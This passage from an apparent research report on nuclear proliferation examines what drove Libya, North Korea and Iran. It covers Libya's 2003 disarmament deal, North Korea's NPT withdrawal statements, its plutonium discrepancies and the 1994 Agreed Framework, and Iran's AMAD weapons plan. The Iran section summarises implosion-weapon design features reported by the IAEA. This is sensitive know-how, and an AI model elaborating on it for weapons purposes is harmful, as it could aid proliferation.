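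Gaddafi suspected a trap and told his foreign minister, Abd al-Rahman Shalgam, that the Americans and British would use an admission to incriminate Libya, as they had incriminated Saddam. Libya's negotiators asked for non-aggression pacts, but the other side answered that Libya had to give up the weapons first. In October American and British officers seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya and confronted the Libyans in private. Saif al-Islam later said that this discretion had reassured his father, because a public announcement could have served as a pretext for war. In December Libya admitted that it had wanted nuclear weapons and surrendered its warhead designs. On 19 December it announced that it was giving up the programme.

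The table compares what the two sides discussed with what happened later.

| Subject | Request or offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and relations | The United States would lift its sanctions if Libya gave up its weapons programmes | Most sanctions ended within two years; full diplomatic relations resumed in May 2006 |
| Safety of the regime | Libya asked for non-aggression pacts and received spoken assurances | Britain signed a letter renouncing force in 2006; the United States gave no written guarantee |
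| Conventional arms | Libya expected to be able to buy defensive weapons | Saif al-Islam was still complaining about slow arms sales in 2009 |
| Economy and education | Libya expected large economic benefits and university places in restricted subjects | Officials said that the economic benefits were disappointing |
| Standing | President Bush offered Libya a "secure and respected place" among nations | Libya won a temporary Security Council seat in 2007 but no invitation to a nuclear summit in 2010 |
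| Disarmament by the five | No known request | Nothing |

The expectations about arms, the economy and universities come from a Libyan statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Libya declares its intention to dismantle its Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003). The Taipei Times (2003) reported that Saif al-Islam gave CNN a similar list. Bush (2003) made the offer of respect in *Remarks on the Decision by Colonel Muammar Abu Minyar al-Qadhafi of Libya*. He also warned that weapons of mass destruction do not bring "influence or prestige", so Washington evidently thought status was part of their attraction.

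In Libya's official communiqué, reproduced in Treky (2003), *Letter dated 19 December 2003 from the Permanent Representative*, the government said it had developed its defences because nobody had seriously answered its call to free the Middle East and Africa of weapons of mass destruction. It encouraged "all countries without exception" to follow Libya's example, beginning with the Middle East. This referred indirectly to Israel and perhaps to the five recognised nuclear powers, but the government set no condition for either. It even noted respectfully that the United States and Britain were permanent members of the Security Council, with responsibility for world peace.

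The talks were secret and the American negotiators had no formal written instructions, so a request for disarmament could have gone unrecorded. But Libya had good reason to publicise one, since many Arab commentators were accusing Gaddafi of giving in. He may have cared about disarmament but thought it hopeless to raise, in which case he was still willing to settle without it.

### Force, diplomacy and money

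Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to give up its programme. Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Gaddafi's announcement came five days after American troops captured Saddam. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, had warned in April 2003 that Iraq's fate showed how dangerous pursuing weapons of mass destruction could be for Libya, according to the Arms Control Association.

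The sequence of events does not support the strongest version of this claim. Libya had brought up its weapons programmes years earlier, and it revealed the most secret parts before Saddam's capture. News of the capture made Gaddafi hesitate, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had to reassure him by telephone. But Libya had feared American force before 2003. Shalgam says the turning point came in 2001, when Bush warned Libya through Algeria's president that he would destroy its weapons if it did not get rid of them. Cigar (2012), in *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament*, reports this claim alongside Shalgam's statement that he himself had advised against the programme in 2000, which makes Shalgam look good. Libya kept importing nuclear equipment until late 2003, so the threat did not work quickly.

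*They Will Laugh at Us* argues that diplomacy persuaded Gaddafi to give up the programme. He had long believed the American threats, but he now came to believe that giving it up would spare him an attack. Washington stopped seeking his overthrow, kept hardliners such as Bolton out of the talks, and showed him that it already knew his secrets. This account explains the timing better than the invasion of Iraq does, though most of the evidence for what Gaddafi believed comes from his son and from Western officials who were proud of the deal.

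A third explanation is economic. In 2003 Libya produced about half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workers were unemployed. Al Majalla identifies ending the Lockerbie sanctions as Gaddafi's main reason for giving up the programme. But the UN had suspended its sanctions in 1999, and the remaining pressure came mainly from American sanctions. *They Will Laugh at Us* quotes Wyn Bowen's study of the case, which concludes that the Libyans most wanted an end to the American sanctions and renewed relations with Washington.

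These explanations are compatible, since sanctions made the programme expensive, American threats made it dangerous, and the talks offered a way out. Libyan officials disagreed about how to weigh these considerations. An American diplomat who joined the talks in Tripoli in January 2004 describes the split in Manara Magazine's *Iran Is Drawing the Wrong Lesson from Libya's Experience* (2026). Musa Kusa, the intelligence chief, wanted better relations with the West, while Abdullah Senussi, Gaddafi's brother-in-law and head of military intelligence, opposed handing over anything. According to the Wilson Center essay, some of the programme's defenders were said to be profiting from the black-market purchases.

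Both sides had reasons to misstate the Iraq war's role in Libya's decision. Bush was running for re-election and needed a success to set against the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Libyan officials were ashamed to look frightened. Gaddafi told Blair that he did not want to seem to have surrendered to Washington, and the officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed felt humiliated when people concluded that he had. Their shame is good evidence that they still cared about their standing, but it also makes their denials about Iraq weak evidence.

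### Missing rewards and Israel's arsenal

Within a year Gaddafi was complaining about the bargain. In December 2004 he told Italian television that Libya was still waiting for its reward, and that North Korea and Iran had asked him what he had received. He wanted a security guarantee, help with civilian nuclear technology, conventional arms, and assurances that nobody would use unconventional weapons against Libya. The last was his closest known approach to a demand about the nuclear powers' own weapons, though it would still have allowed them to keep those weapons.

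The officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 also felt cheated, and disliked being treated as second-class participants at international meetings. This testimony is among the most credible she collected, because it went against the government's public claim that the decision had been a success. It is better evidence of how the officials felt when she interviewed them than of why Gaddafi had wanted a bomb 35 years earlier.

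In November 2009 Libya refused to let a Russian aircraft land and collect the last of the country's enriched uranium, 5.2 kilograms in seven transport casks. Some observers blamed Gaddafi's anger at not being allowed to pitch his tent in New York during a visit to the United Nations. Saif al-Islam cited trade restrictions, slow arms sales and a lack of "respect". Gaddafi was also offended when Washington left Libya out of the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit, a complaint that an invitation would have met without changing any nuclear rule.

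Gaddafi also complained about unequal treatment. By late 2009 he was arguing that all Arab states would have a right to nuclear weapons if Israel did not give up its own. Braut-Hegghammer lists Western tolerance of Israel's arsenal among the slights that soured him on the agreement. He may well have sincerely resented this regional double standard, but he had given up his programme even though Israel possessed nuclear weapons throughout the 2003 talks. He seems to have pressed the point harder once he was disappointed with his rewards. The complaint also helped him answer critics in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, who said he had strengthened Israel by disarming for nothing.

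### What other governments learned from Gaddafi's fall

In March 2011 the United States, Britain and other countries began air strikes in support of an uprising against Gaddafi. Britain had promised in the 2006 letter not to use force against Libya's political independence. President Obama's advisers mainly wanted to prevent a massacre. *They Will Laugh at Us* finds that none of the senior officials seems to have raised the 2003 bargain at the decisive meeting, although a few younger staff members worried that Iran might conclude it needed a bomb.

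By 2008 Braut-Hegghammer had reported that, according to his son Saif al-Islam, Gaddafi worried that the West would attempt regime change if he gave up the programme. Saif al-Islam had argued then that disarming would make the regime safer. In 2011 he told Russian television that Libya's experience was a "good lesson for anybody". An unnamed person close to Gaddafi told a Russian reporter that Gaddafi's only regret was ending the nuclear work. Both spoke during the bombing and had strong reason to present it as a betrayal.

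A North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called Libya's disarmament a form of American aggression, and North Korean officials had said earlier that nuclear weapons would have saved Iraq's government. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his equipment like a child pleased with a piece of chocolate, and said Iran had instead increased its nuclear efforts. Saif al-Islam claimed that North Korea and Iran had both told the Libyans that disarming was a mistake. These remarks concern broken promises and defenceless states, and do not refer to the five recognised nuclear powers' failure to disarm.

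Both programmes predated the intervention in Libya. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, and Iran's secret work was decades old. The intervention gave both governments another argument for keeping what they had. Cigar predicted in January 2012 that it would also encourage other states to seek the bomb, but much of his evidence is press commentary, which reflects opinion more than government decisions. In Belarus, which had given up the nuclear weapons on its soil, the head of the security council asked in 2011 what the country's guarantees were worth, but Belarus stayed in the treaty.

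The American diplomat writing in Manara Magazine thinks that Khamenei misread the case. He blames Gaddafi's fall on repression, corruption and economic mismanagement, and points out that chemical weapons did not save Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria in 2024. Misrule explains why Libyans rebelled, but the North Koreans and Iranians were talking about foreign intervention, which Western governments would have found much riskier against a nuclear-armed Libya. Keeping the programme might not have given Gaddafi a bomb in time, however. In 2003 IAEA inspectors thought that Libya was three to four years from starting its centrifuge plant, and it still lacked the people to run one.

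## North Korea: withdrawal statements and the negotiating record

North Korea gave its reasons for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in two statements ten years apart. The government had to make a security argument both times to satisfy Article X, so what it added or left out is more informative than the argument itself.

### Two statements of reasons

North Korea's withdrawal notice of 12 March 1993, reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), begins with Team Spirit, a joint exercise that American and South Korean forces had suspended in 1992 and had just resumed. North Korea called the exercise a rehearsal for nuclear war. It said it had accepted inspections on the understanding that the treaty's depositaries, the United States, Britain and Russia, would not station nuclear weapons in Korea or threaten the North with them.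 President George H. W. Bush had announced in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw such weapons, but North Korea dismissed this as a trick and complained that nobody had inspected the American bases.

The government also criticised the IAEA, whose Board had called on 25 February for access to two sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre. North Korea replied that these were ordinary military sites, that its enemy had fabricated the intelligence behind the request, and that granting access would open one base after another to American spying. It also accused the agency of "dual criteria" for pressing North Korea while tacitly approving moves by Japan and South Korea towards nuclear weapons, and it claimed to be defending the interests of developing countries.

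These last points are fairness grievances about how the IAEA treated North Korea and its neighbours. The government did not object to five states being allowed to keep nuclear weapons and did not ask them to disarm. It said its position would not change until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the IAEA's staff became impartial again.

North Korea gave somewhat different reasons in its statement of 10 January 2003. In *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), the English version issued by the state news agency KCNA, the government complained that President George W. Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. It said Washington had wrecked the two countries' 1994 agreement, the Agreed Framework, by stopping deliveries of fuel oil, and had refused to sign a non-aggression treaty. It called the IAEA a servant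 of the United States. The statement no longer mentioned Japan, South Korea or the developing countries. The government also denied that it intended to produce nuclear weapons, but it tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

| Kind of reason | March 1993 | January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| American threat | Team Spirit; nuclear weapons allegedly still in the South | "Axis of evil"; plans for pre-emptive nuclear attack; talk of blockade |
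| Conduct of the IAEA | Demand to inspect two sites; use of American intelligence | Two resolutions and a threat to go to the Security Council |
| Sovereignty | Exposure of military bases | National dignity and the right of self-defence |
| Unequal treatment | Leniency towards Japan and South Korea; no inspection of American bases | Silence about American breaches |
| Broken promises | Nuclear threats continued after North Korea accepted inspections | Fuel oil stopped; Agreed Framework abandoned |
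| Disarmament by the five | Not raised | Not raised |

In a longer account of the withdrawal later that month, KCNA (2003) described the nuclear problem as a matter between North Korea and the United States alone, which a non-aggression treaty could settle. Such a treaty would not have changed the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers, so a government withdrawing because of those privileges would have had little reason to propose it.

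### The suspended notice

North Korea's withdrawal notice of 12 March 1993 would have taken effect on 12 June. In April, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States publicly questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events of the kind Article X requires. On 11 May the Security Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider and to honour its safeguards agreement but imposed no penalty. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Pakistan abstained. On 11 June, after talks in New York, North Korea and the United States issued a joint statement in which North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary".

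North Korea concluded that it had a "unique status", neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it. According to KCNA, the safeguards agreement stopped operating on 12 June 1993, after which inspectors could only keep their monitoring equipment running, for instance by changing tapes and batteries. The IAEA maintained that the agreement was still in force. North Korea's promise in the Agreed Framework to remain a party to the treaty is also hard to reconcile with its claim to a unique status.

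In 2003 North Korea argued that only one day of the notice period was left. The treaty does not provide for suspending a notice, but the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allow a state to revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. If North Korea's suspension of its notice amounted to a revocation, it had to give a new notice and wait another three months, which is why most governments date the withdrawal to 10 April 2003. Some lawyers object more broadly that a state should not be able to escape a finding of non-compliance by leaving, but Article X contains no such exception.

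If North Korea's withdrawal was valid, its later nuclear tests broke Security Council resolutions but not the treaty. After the first test, in October 2006, the Council demanded in Resolution 1718 that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal. This wording left open whether the withdrawal had taken effect.

The case led several governments to propose measures to discourage withdrawal. In Resolution 1887, of September 2009, the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment. Other proposals would have the Council meet automatically when a state gives notice of withdrawal, or keep inspectors in the country until they have accounted for all its nuclear material. Many non-aligned members see these ideas as rewriting Article X.

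Withdrawal bills in Iran's parliament have made these proposals more pressing, but the proposals might not have stopped North Korea. It had built its plutonium plants largely by itself, so suppliers could have reclaimed little. China was also unwilling in 1993 to vote even for a resolution that imposed no penalties.

### What Pyongyang told its allies

Soviet-bloc diplomats in Pyongyang reported for decades on what North Korean officials told them in private. Their reports are the nearest equivalent to Saddam's recordings, but North Korea was usually asking these governments for something and sometimes lied to them. In February 1976, two North Korean diplomats told a Hungarian official that their country already had nuclear warheads aimed at Seoul and Tokyo. In *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*, Szalontai and Radchenko connect this false claim to a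 campaign to create a war scare and force the great powers to turn their attention to Korea.

North Korea's foreign minister, Pak Song Ch'ol, complained privately about unequal rules six years before the treaty opened for signature. In August 1962, the Soviet ambassador briefed him on proposals to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Soviet record, which appears in the Cold War International History Project's *The History of North Korean Attitudes Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2005), Pak asked who could impose such a treaty on countries without nuclear weapons. He said the Americans had a large stockpile and asked whether "we are to be forbidden even to think" about making such weapons.

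Pak's objection was mainly strategic. He said nuclear weapons helped the Americans hold on to Taiwan, South Korea and South Vietnam, and that a ban would preserve their advantage. He also saw no reason why China should not work on a bomb. He was defending his own side's right to catch up, and he would presumably have welcomed a rule that disarmed the Americans, whether or not it was fair to others.

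Other North Koreans were curious about a bomb at about the same time. In 1963 an engineer asked Soviet specialists whether his country could build one. When they said its economy was too weak, he replied that the workers would labour without pay for several years. His question does not prove that the government had a programme. The East German ambassador also reported that North Koreans were asking German universities for information about nuclear weapons, though he thought China was behind the requests.

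From 1967 North Korea repeatedly asked Moscow and its allies for a nuclear power station. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it distrusted Kim Il Sung's intentions, but built them in East Germany, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. South Korea was also developing nuclear power. In 1977 Soviet officials noted that Pyongyang wanted a station for prestige, and the Embassy of Hungary in North Korea (1985) reported that Premier Kang Song-san still hoped one would offset the station already running in the South. Status was clearly a motive, but North Korea was comparing itself with South Korea and its own allies rather than with the five recognised nuclear powers.

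North Korea had also objected to the treaty before joining. In February 1968 it agreed with Romania that the treaty should not put small countries at a disadvantage and that the nuclear powers should help them use atomic energy. Soviet refusals gave North Korea reason to make this complaint about civilian technology. When Soviet diplomats asked in 1969 whether it would be good for Japan to have the bomb, the North Koreans conceded that it would not, but they continued to oppose the treaty in general.

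North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985. KCNA says that Moscow made membership a condition of supplying reactors, and that Pyongyang also hoped to remove the American nuclear threat. Szalontai and Radchenko found that Moscow and Pyongyang had nearly agreed on the reactors by February 1985, because Moscow wanted better relations. They say Moscow still pressed for membership, to avoid foreign criticism and to constrain Kim. Both accounts suggest that North Korea, like Libya, joined largely to get a reactor and not because it had come to accept the treaty's terms.

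The Soviet power station never got beyond a survey of the site. North Korea's own small reactor at Yongbyon, which began operating in 1986, uses graphite and natural uranium and is well suited to making plutonium for bombs. According to KCNA, North Korea chose the design because it had its own uranium and graphite. Szalontai accepts that the country could not enrich uranium at the time for a light-water reactor, the type most countries use for electricity. But he points to officials' repeated remarks about wanting nuclear weapons, and concludes that they wanted both electricity and a military option.

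The archives also contain evidence that North Korea feared American nuclear weapons. In 1983 Bulgarian diplomats urged it to join a nuclear treaty, and officials replied that they had no grounds to do so while the United States kept nuclear weapons in the South. (In translation, Rátkai's *Report, Embassy of Hungary in North Korea to the Hungarian Foreign Ministry* (1983) identifies the treaty as the 1963 test ban, while the archive's summary says it was the Non-Proliferation Treaty.) In October 1986 Kim Il Sung told the East German leader, Erich Honecker, that the Americans had more than 1,000 warheads in the South and that two would be enough to destroy his country. The United States did have nuclear weapons there, but by then far fewer than he claimed.

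### The missing plutonium

North Korea delayed signing its safeguards agreement until January 1992. According to KCNA, it signed only after Bush had withdrawn U.S. nuclear weapons from South Korea, the Team Spirit military exercises had stopped, and American officials had agreed to high-level talks. This sequence fits a security motive, but the delay also gave North Korea several years to run its reactor without full inspections.

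In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from the fuel of its small reactor. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste. The compositions did not match, as they should have if both had come from the same fuel in a single operation, and neither fitted what North Korea had said about how long the fuel had been in the reactor. Inspectors could also estimate when the plutonium was last purified from the amount of americium in a sample, because one form of plutonium steadily turns into americium. The analysis pointed to several rounds of separation. In January 1993 the IAEA told North Korea that it might be hiding grams or kilograms of plutonium, and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb.

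The two disputed sites seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work. In September 1992 North Korea let officials see the visible part of a building at one of them. The IAEA later learned that the building had an underground level and asked to return and take samples. North Korea refused. In a memorandum to the treaty's 1995 conference, it still argued that the two sites were conventional military sites exempt from inspection.

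The charge of bias had some basis. The IAEA acknowledged using information from a third party, and the United States had supplied satellite photographs. North Korea was still formally at war with the US-led side, since the Korean War had ended in an armistice. Its leaders had reason to fear that inspectors' findings would reach American military planners, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. The complaint about South Korea also looks stronger in hindsight, because South Korean scientists had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982. The IAEA did not learn of this until 2004. The Nautilus Institute's *Korean Peninsula Nuclear Issue* claims that North Korean intelligence knew of secret South Korean experiments much earlier.

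The dispute began with samples that North Korea itself had handed over, and their chemistry did not depend on American photographs. On 19 March 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets as long as inspectors could take samples. North Korea replied that the special inspections were not open to discussion. Other governments did not share its view of the agency. The Board adopted its February resolution without a vote, and only China and Libya voted against the finding of non-compliance on 1 April.

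In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct its operating history. It then bargained for an agreement that postponed full inspections for years. This suggests that North Korea complained of bias mainly to keep the plutonium hidden. Officials may also have believed the complaint, but even if the IAEA had treated them better, its inspections would still have exposed the plutonium.

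### The bargain of 1994 and its collapse

In private talks in July 1993, the chief North Korean negotiator, Kang Sok Ju, offered to exchange the country's graphite reactors for light-water ones, according to *Going Critical* (2004) by Joel Wit, Daniel Poneman and Robert Gallucci, who all worked on the American side. North Korea was again asking for the technology that Moscow had refused it. The talks then stalled, and after North Korea unloaded the fuel in 1994, the United States prepared for sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. In June former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and persuaded Kim Il Sung to accept a freeze. Kim died in July, and his son Kim Jong Il's government signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

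North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant under inspection and eventually to dismantle them. A US-led consortium would build two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003, and the United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The two governments would move towards normal relations, and the United States would give North Korea formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium production until a significant part of the reactor project was finished, but it had to do so before the key nuclear parts were delivered.

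The freeze held for eight years, but the rest of the agreement moved slowly. KCNA complains that the reactor contract came almost eight months late, that ground-breaking came only in August 1997, and that Washington did not ease most sanctions until 1999. By 2003 the builders had done little more than prepare the site. These complaints have a good deal of truth, but they concern a broken bargain with one government and would have been just as strong if the Non-Proliferation Treaty had treated all its members alike.

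The table shows what North Korea sought at the main turning points. The last two rows take the story past the withdrawal.

| Date | What North Korea sought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Removal of American nuclear weapons from the South; assurances against attack | Weapons removed; Team Spirit suspended; safeguards agreement signed |
| June 1993 | Assurances against force and respect for its sovereignty | Joint statement; withdrawal suspended |
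| October 1994 | Light-water reactors, fuel oil, assurances and normal relations | Agreed Framework; plutonium work frozen |
| January 2003 | A non-aggression treaty | Washington stated that it did not intend to invade but signed no treaty |
| September 2005 | Aid, normal relations and a light-water reactor | North Korea promised to give up its weapons and rejoin the treaty; it tested a bomb a year later |
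| February 2019 | Relief from the main UN sanctions in return for closing Yongbyon | No agreement |

North Korea did not make disarmament by the five recognised nuclear powers a condition at any of these points. It came closest in January 2013, when its foreign ministry declared that the Korean peninsula could not be free of nuclear weapons until the whole world was. This demand was a convenient way to refuse to disarm. By then North Korea had carried out two nuclear tests and was about to conduct a third, and the Security Council had just tightened sanctions.

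### Enrichment, Iraq and the timing of the withdrawal

In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, told officials in Pyongyang that Washington knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The Americans said that the North Korean official Kang Sok Ju admitted it, but North Korea later denied that he had. The dispute over what Kang meant matters less now that there is other evidence of enrichment. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in his memoirs that A. Q. Khan, who also supplied Libya, had sent North Korea centrifuges, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. Some critics of the Bush administration still think that it exaggerated how advanced the programme was by 2002 and abandoned a freeze on plutonium in response.

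On 14 November Washington and its partners decided to stop the fuel oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 6 January the Board demanded that North Korea cooperate, and Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, warned that the case would otherwise go to the Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal four days later. Its ambassador to the UN warned the same day that sanctions would be "a declaration of war", according to *UN/Korea* (Donahower 2003).

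Meanwhile, American forces were gathering around Iraq, another member of Bush's "axis". KCNA asserted that Bush had marked North Korea for attack after Afghanistan and Iraq. North Korea may have acted fast because it feared being next, and also because the United States could hardly start another war while preparing for one in Iraq. Nobody outside the North Korean leadership knows which reason mattered more.

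The Iraq war can explain some of North Korea's hurry but not its enrichment programme, which began before Bush took office. The withdrawal statement of January 2003 also predates the invasion by more than two months. Saddam's fall seems to have hardened North Korea's position. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) reports Pyongyang's vow to avoid the "miserable fate" of Iraq, and by the end of June North Korea said it had extracted the plutonium from some 8,000 fuel rods that had been sealed since 1994.

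### Four readings of the record

Many analysts explain North Korea's programme as deterrence by a state that had lost its protector. A Soviet policy document described by the Wilson Center proposed limiting military aid to strictly defensive weapons and developing economic ties with Seoul. When the Soviet foreign minister came to Pyongyang in September 1990 to say that Moscow would recognise South Korea, his hosts replied that they would have to provide for themselves some of the weapons for which they had relied on the alliance. China recognised South Korea two years later. The loss of allied support explains why the bomb became more valuable around 1990, but not why North Korea had begun building the Yongbyon reactor about ten years earlier. North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in 2024 but has kept its weapons, perhaps because its leaders remember how the last alliance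 ended.

Others regard the programme as a bargaining tool. North Korea used the 1993 notice to obtain direct talks with Washington, which it had sought for years, and then reactors and oil. In *Disarming Strangers* (1997), Leon Sigal argued that North Korea cooperated when the United States did and retaliated when the United States broke its word. The freeze on plutonium supports his argument. The secret enrichment is harder to explain this way, because a government gains no leverage from a programme that the other side does not know about. It may have been insurance in case the bargain failed. The bargaining account also works less well after 2019, when North Korea stopped offering to trade its weapons for concessions.

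Regime politics is the least documented of the four explanations. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* credits Kim Il Sung with conceiving the programme. Kim Jong Il had taken command of the army in December 1991, and he put the country on a war footing four days before the 1993 notice. A confrontation with the United States may have helped him secure the succession, but no records from inside the leadership have come to light. The Nautilus Institute's *The Kims' Obsession* describes regime survival as the common theme of the Soviet-bloc archives. That motive is hard to separate from deterrence, because the government treats its own fall and the country's defeat as the same thing.

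The last explanation is that Kim Il Sung wanted a bomb from early on and that every later crisis was a pretext. The conversations of 1962 and 1963 give this some support, as does *North Korea's Quest for Nuclear Weapons* (2016), which finds that North Korea consistently evaded nuclear commitments even to its allies. *Peaceful Origins of North Korea's Nuclear Programme in the Cold War Period* disagrees, arguing that economic aims came first between 1945 and 1965 and that historians have read the later weapons programme back into those years. The long intervals between rounds of plutonium production also suggest that the government was keeping the option of a bomb open.

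North Korea could have taken an early interest in nuclear weapons and decided to build them later, much as Iraq did before and after the Osirak strike. It most likely developed a nuclear option over several decades, partly for energy and prestige, and then built an arsenal after the Cold War out of fear for the regime. The treaty's separate rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states played no clear part in either step.

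### North Korea's own account of its status

North Korea has called itself a nuclear-armed state in its constitution since 2012. A law of September 2022 allows a nuclear strike if an attack, nuclear or not, on the leadership or important strategic targets seems imminent, and requires one "automatically and immediately" if an enemy endangers the command system. Kim Jong Un, who succeeded his father in 2011, said that the law made the country's nuclear status irreversible. A constitutional amendment of 2023 added a commitment to keep developing the weapons. Outside analysts estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

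The same law describes North Korea as a responsible nuclear-weapon state. It forbids sharing nuclear weapons with other countries, much as Article I forbids the recognised five from doing so. It also rules out using them against states that have none, unless those states join a nuclear power in attacking North Korea. Some of the five's own pledges contain a similar exception. Copying their rules this closely suggests that North Korea does not object to the existence of an upper tier of nuclear states.

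In September 2025 Kim said that he would never give up his nuclear weapons but could talk to Washington if it stopped asking him to disarm. He added that the world knew what the United States does to countries after they disarm. North Korean officials had earlier drawn the same lesson from Libya. The dispute over the 2026 conference's final draft showed that the treaty's members cannot yet agree on how to respond to North Korea.

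## Iran's hidden weapons work: inspection files and the seized archive

Iran denies that it ever sought nuclear weapons, so it has never explained why it worked on them. The evidence of this work comes from IAEA inspections, foreign intelligence and a large collection of documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. These sources cover sites, equipment and tests in detail but contain very little about what Iran's leaders wanted the weapons for. Most accounts of the motive are based on the timing of the work and a few remarks by senior officials.

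### The restart during the war with Iraq

The shah's government started Iran's nuclear programme in 1974. Ayatollah Khomeini, who took power in the 1979 revolution, thought nuclear weapons were contrary to Islam. According to *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* (Farago, 2025), he froze the contracts for German and French reactors and cut the atomic energy organisation's staff. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Three months after the revolution, Ayatollah Mohammad Beheshti reportedly told his aides that Iran needed nuclear weapons. A former energy adviser to the shah recalled being told by one of Khomeini's advisers in May 1979 that he had a duty to build the bomb. Both stories are second-hand, but if they are true, some of Khomeini's circle wanted a bomb before Iraq invaded in September 1980.

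The war with Iraq gave Iran more reason to want a bomb. Iraq began using chemical weapons in about 1983, while the Soviet Union and France sold it arms and the United States tried to stop arms sales to Iran. In 1984 Iran asked the German company Kraftwerk Union to finish two reactors at Bushehr, but the company refused to work there until the war ended. A. Q. Khan, who later supplied Libya, visited Iran secretly in 1986 and 1987. According to Farago, the visits led to an agreement to train Iranian scientists in Pakistan, and Khan sold Iran centrifuge blueprints and 400 centrifuges. The request to Kraftwerk is weak evidence that Iran wanted weapons, since a civilian programme also needs reactors. The secret centrifuge deal is better evidence, because Iran had no working power reactor that needed enriched fuel.

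In mid-1988 Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards, wrote to Khomeini that Iran could win the war with Iraq only with more men, more money and new arms, including atomic weapons. That October Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, told the Guards that chemical and biological weapons had proved "very decisive" and that the world's moral teachings had little effect once a war became serious.

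In a 2015 interview reported by The Jordan Times, Rafsanjani, president from 1989 to 1997, said that officials had wanted a nuclear option in case the enemy used a nuclear weapon, but that "it never became real". The Algemeiner's *Former Iranian President Admits to Country’s Pursuit of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) gives an opposition group's translation, in which he adds that peaceful use was the basic doctrine but that officials never gave up the idea of another path if Iran came under threat. Iran had just signed a nuclear deal with the major powers, so he had reason to describe the old plans as defensive and abandoned.

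Rafsanjani had also raised the Iran-Iraq war with Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA in February 2004. *An IAEA Conversation with Rafsanjani* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that Rafsanjani nearly wept as he described the results of an Iraqi gas attack. Hibbs infers that such attacks led Iran to start weapons research, but he found no record of who ordered it. Rafsanjani was speaking to the people investigating his country and may have wanted their sympathy, though his distress was probably real.

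Rafsanjani also told ElBaradei that the rest of the world had barely responded to the gas attacks. This complaint is partly about fairness, because other governments had let Iraq break the ban on chemical weapons. But he concluded in 1988 that the law would not protect Iran. Punishing Iraq might have changed his mind, but more equal nuclear rules would not have addressed the gas attacks.

### From a research centre to five warheads

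The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes weapons-related work that began in the late 1980s at the Physics Research Centre, which had military links. By the early 2000s the work had moved into the AMAD Plan, a project led by the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh.

AMAD's designers were working on an implosion bomb, in which high explosives surround a core of highly enriched uranium and must detonate almost simultaneously to squeeze it evenly. A neutron source then starts the chain reaction. The IAEA had information that Iran had developed detonators that fired within a microsecond of one another, tested explosives in a hemispherical arrangement, and studied how to fit a round payload into its Shahab-3 missile. The agency concluded that this work had not advanced beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and that there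 were no credible signs of any weapons work after 2009, according to The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*.

The seized archive suggests that Iran had got much further. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes what Israeli officials showed a Harvard team. Iran had an approved and budgeted plan to make five 10-kiloton weapons, each somewhat less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, and to carry out an underground test. By 2003 it had settled on a design and was choosing a test site. It had also dug a tunnel at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, for casting and machining uranium parts. Its engineers practised with tungsten, apparently to avoid leaving traces of uranium. More than a dozen foreign experts helped, but the team saw no evidence that a foreign government did.

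Iran lacked the highly enriched uranium for a weapon's core. It had hardly any centrifuges running in 2003, and one document shows money set aside to buy the material abroad. Arnold and colleagues find it odd that Iran's leaders decided to build weapons, apparently in the late 1990s, before they had a clear way to make the core. They suggest that a second delivery of help from Khan's network may have made the leaders more confident.

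One document indicates that a committee approved the decision. Arnold and colleagues say the committee's members at the time included President Mohammad Khatami and Hassan Rouhani, who later became president, although the document does not name them. If the papers are genuine, the programme was state policy rather than the private project of a few officers or scientists.

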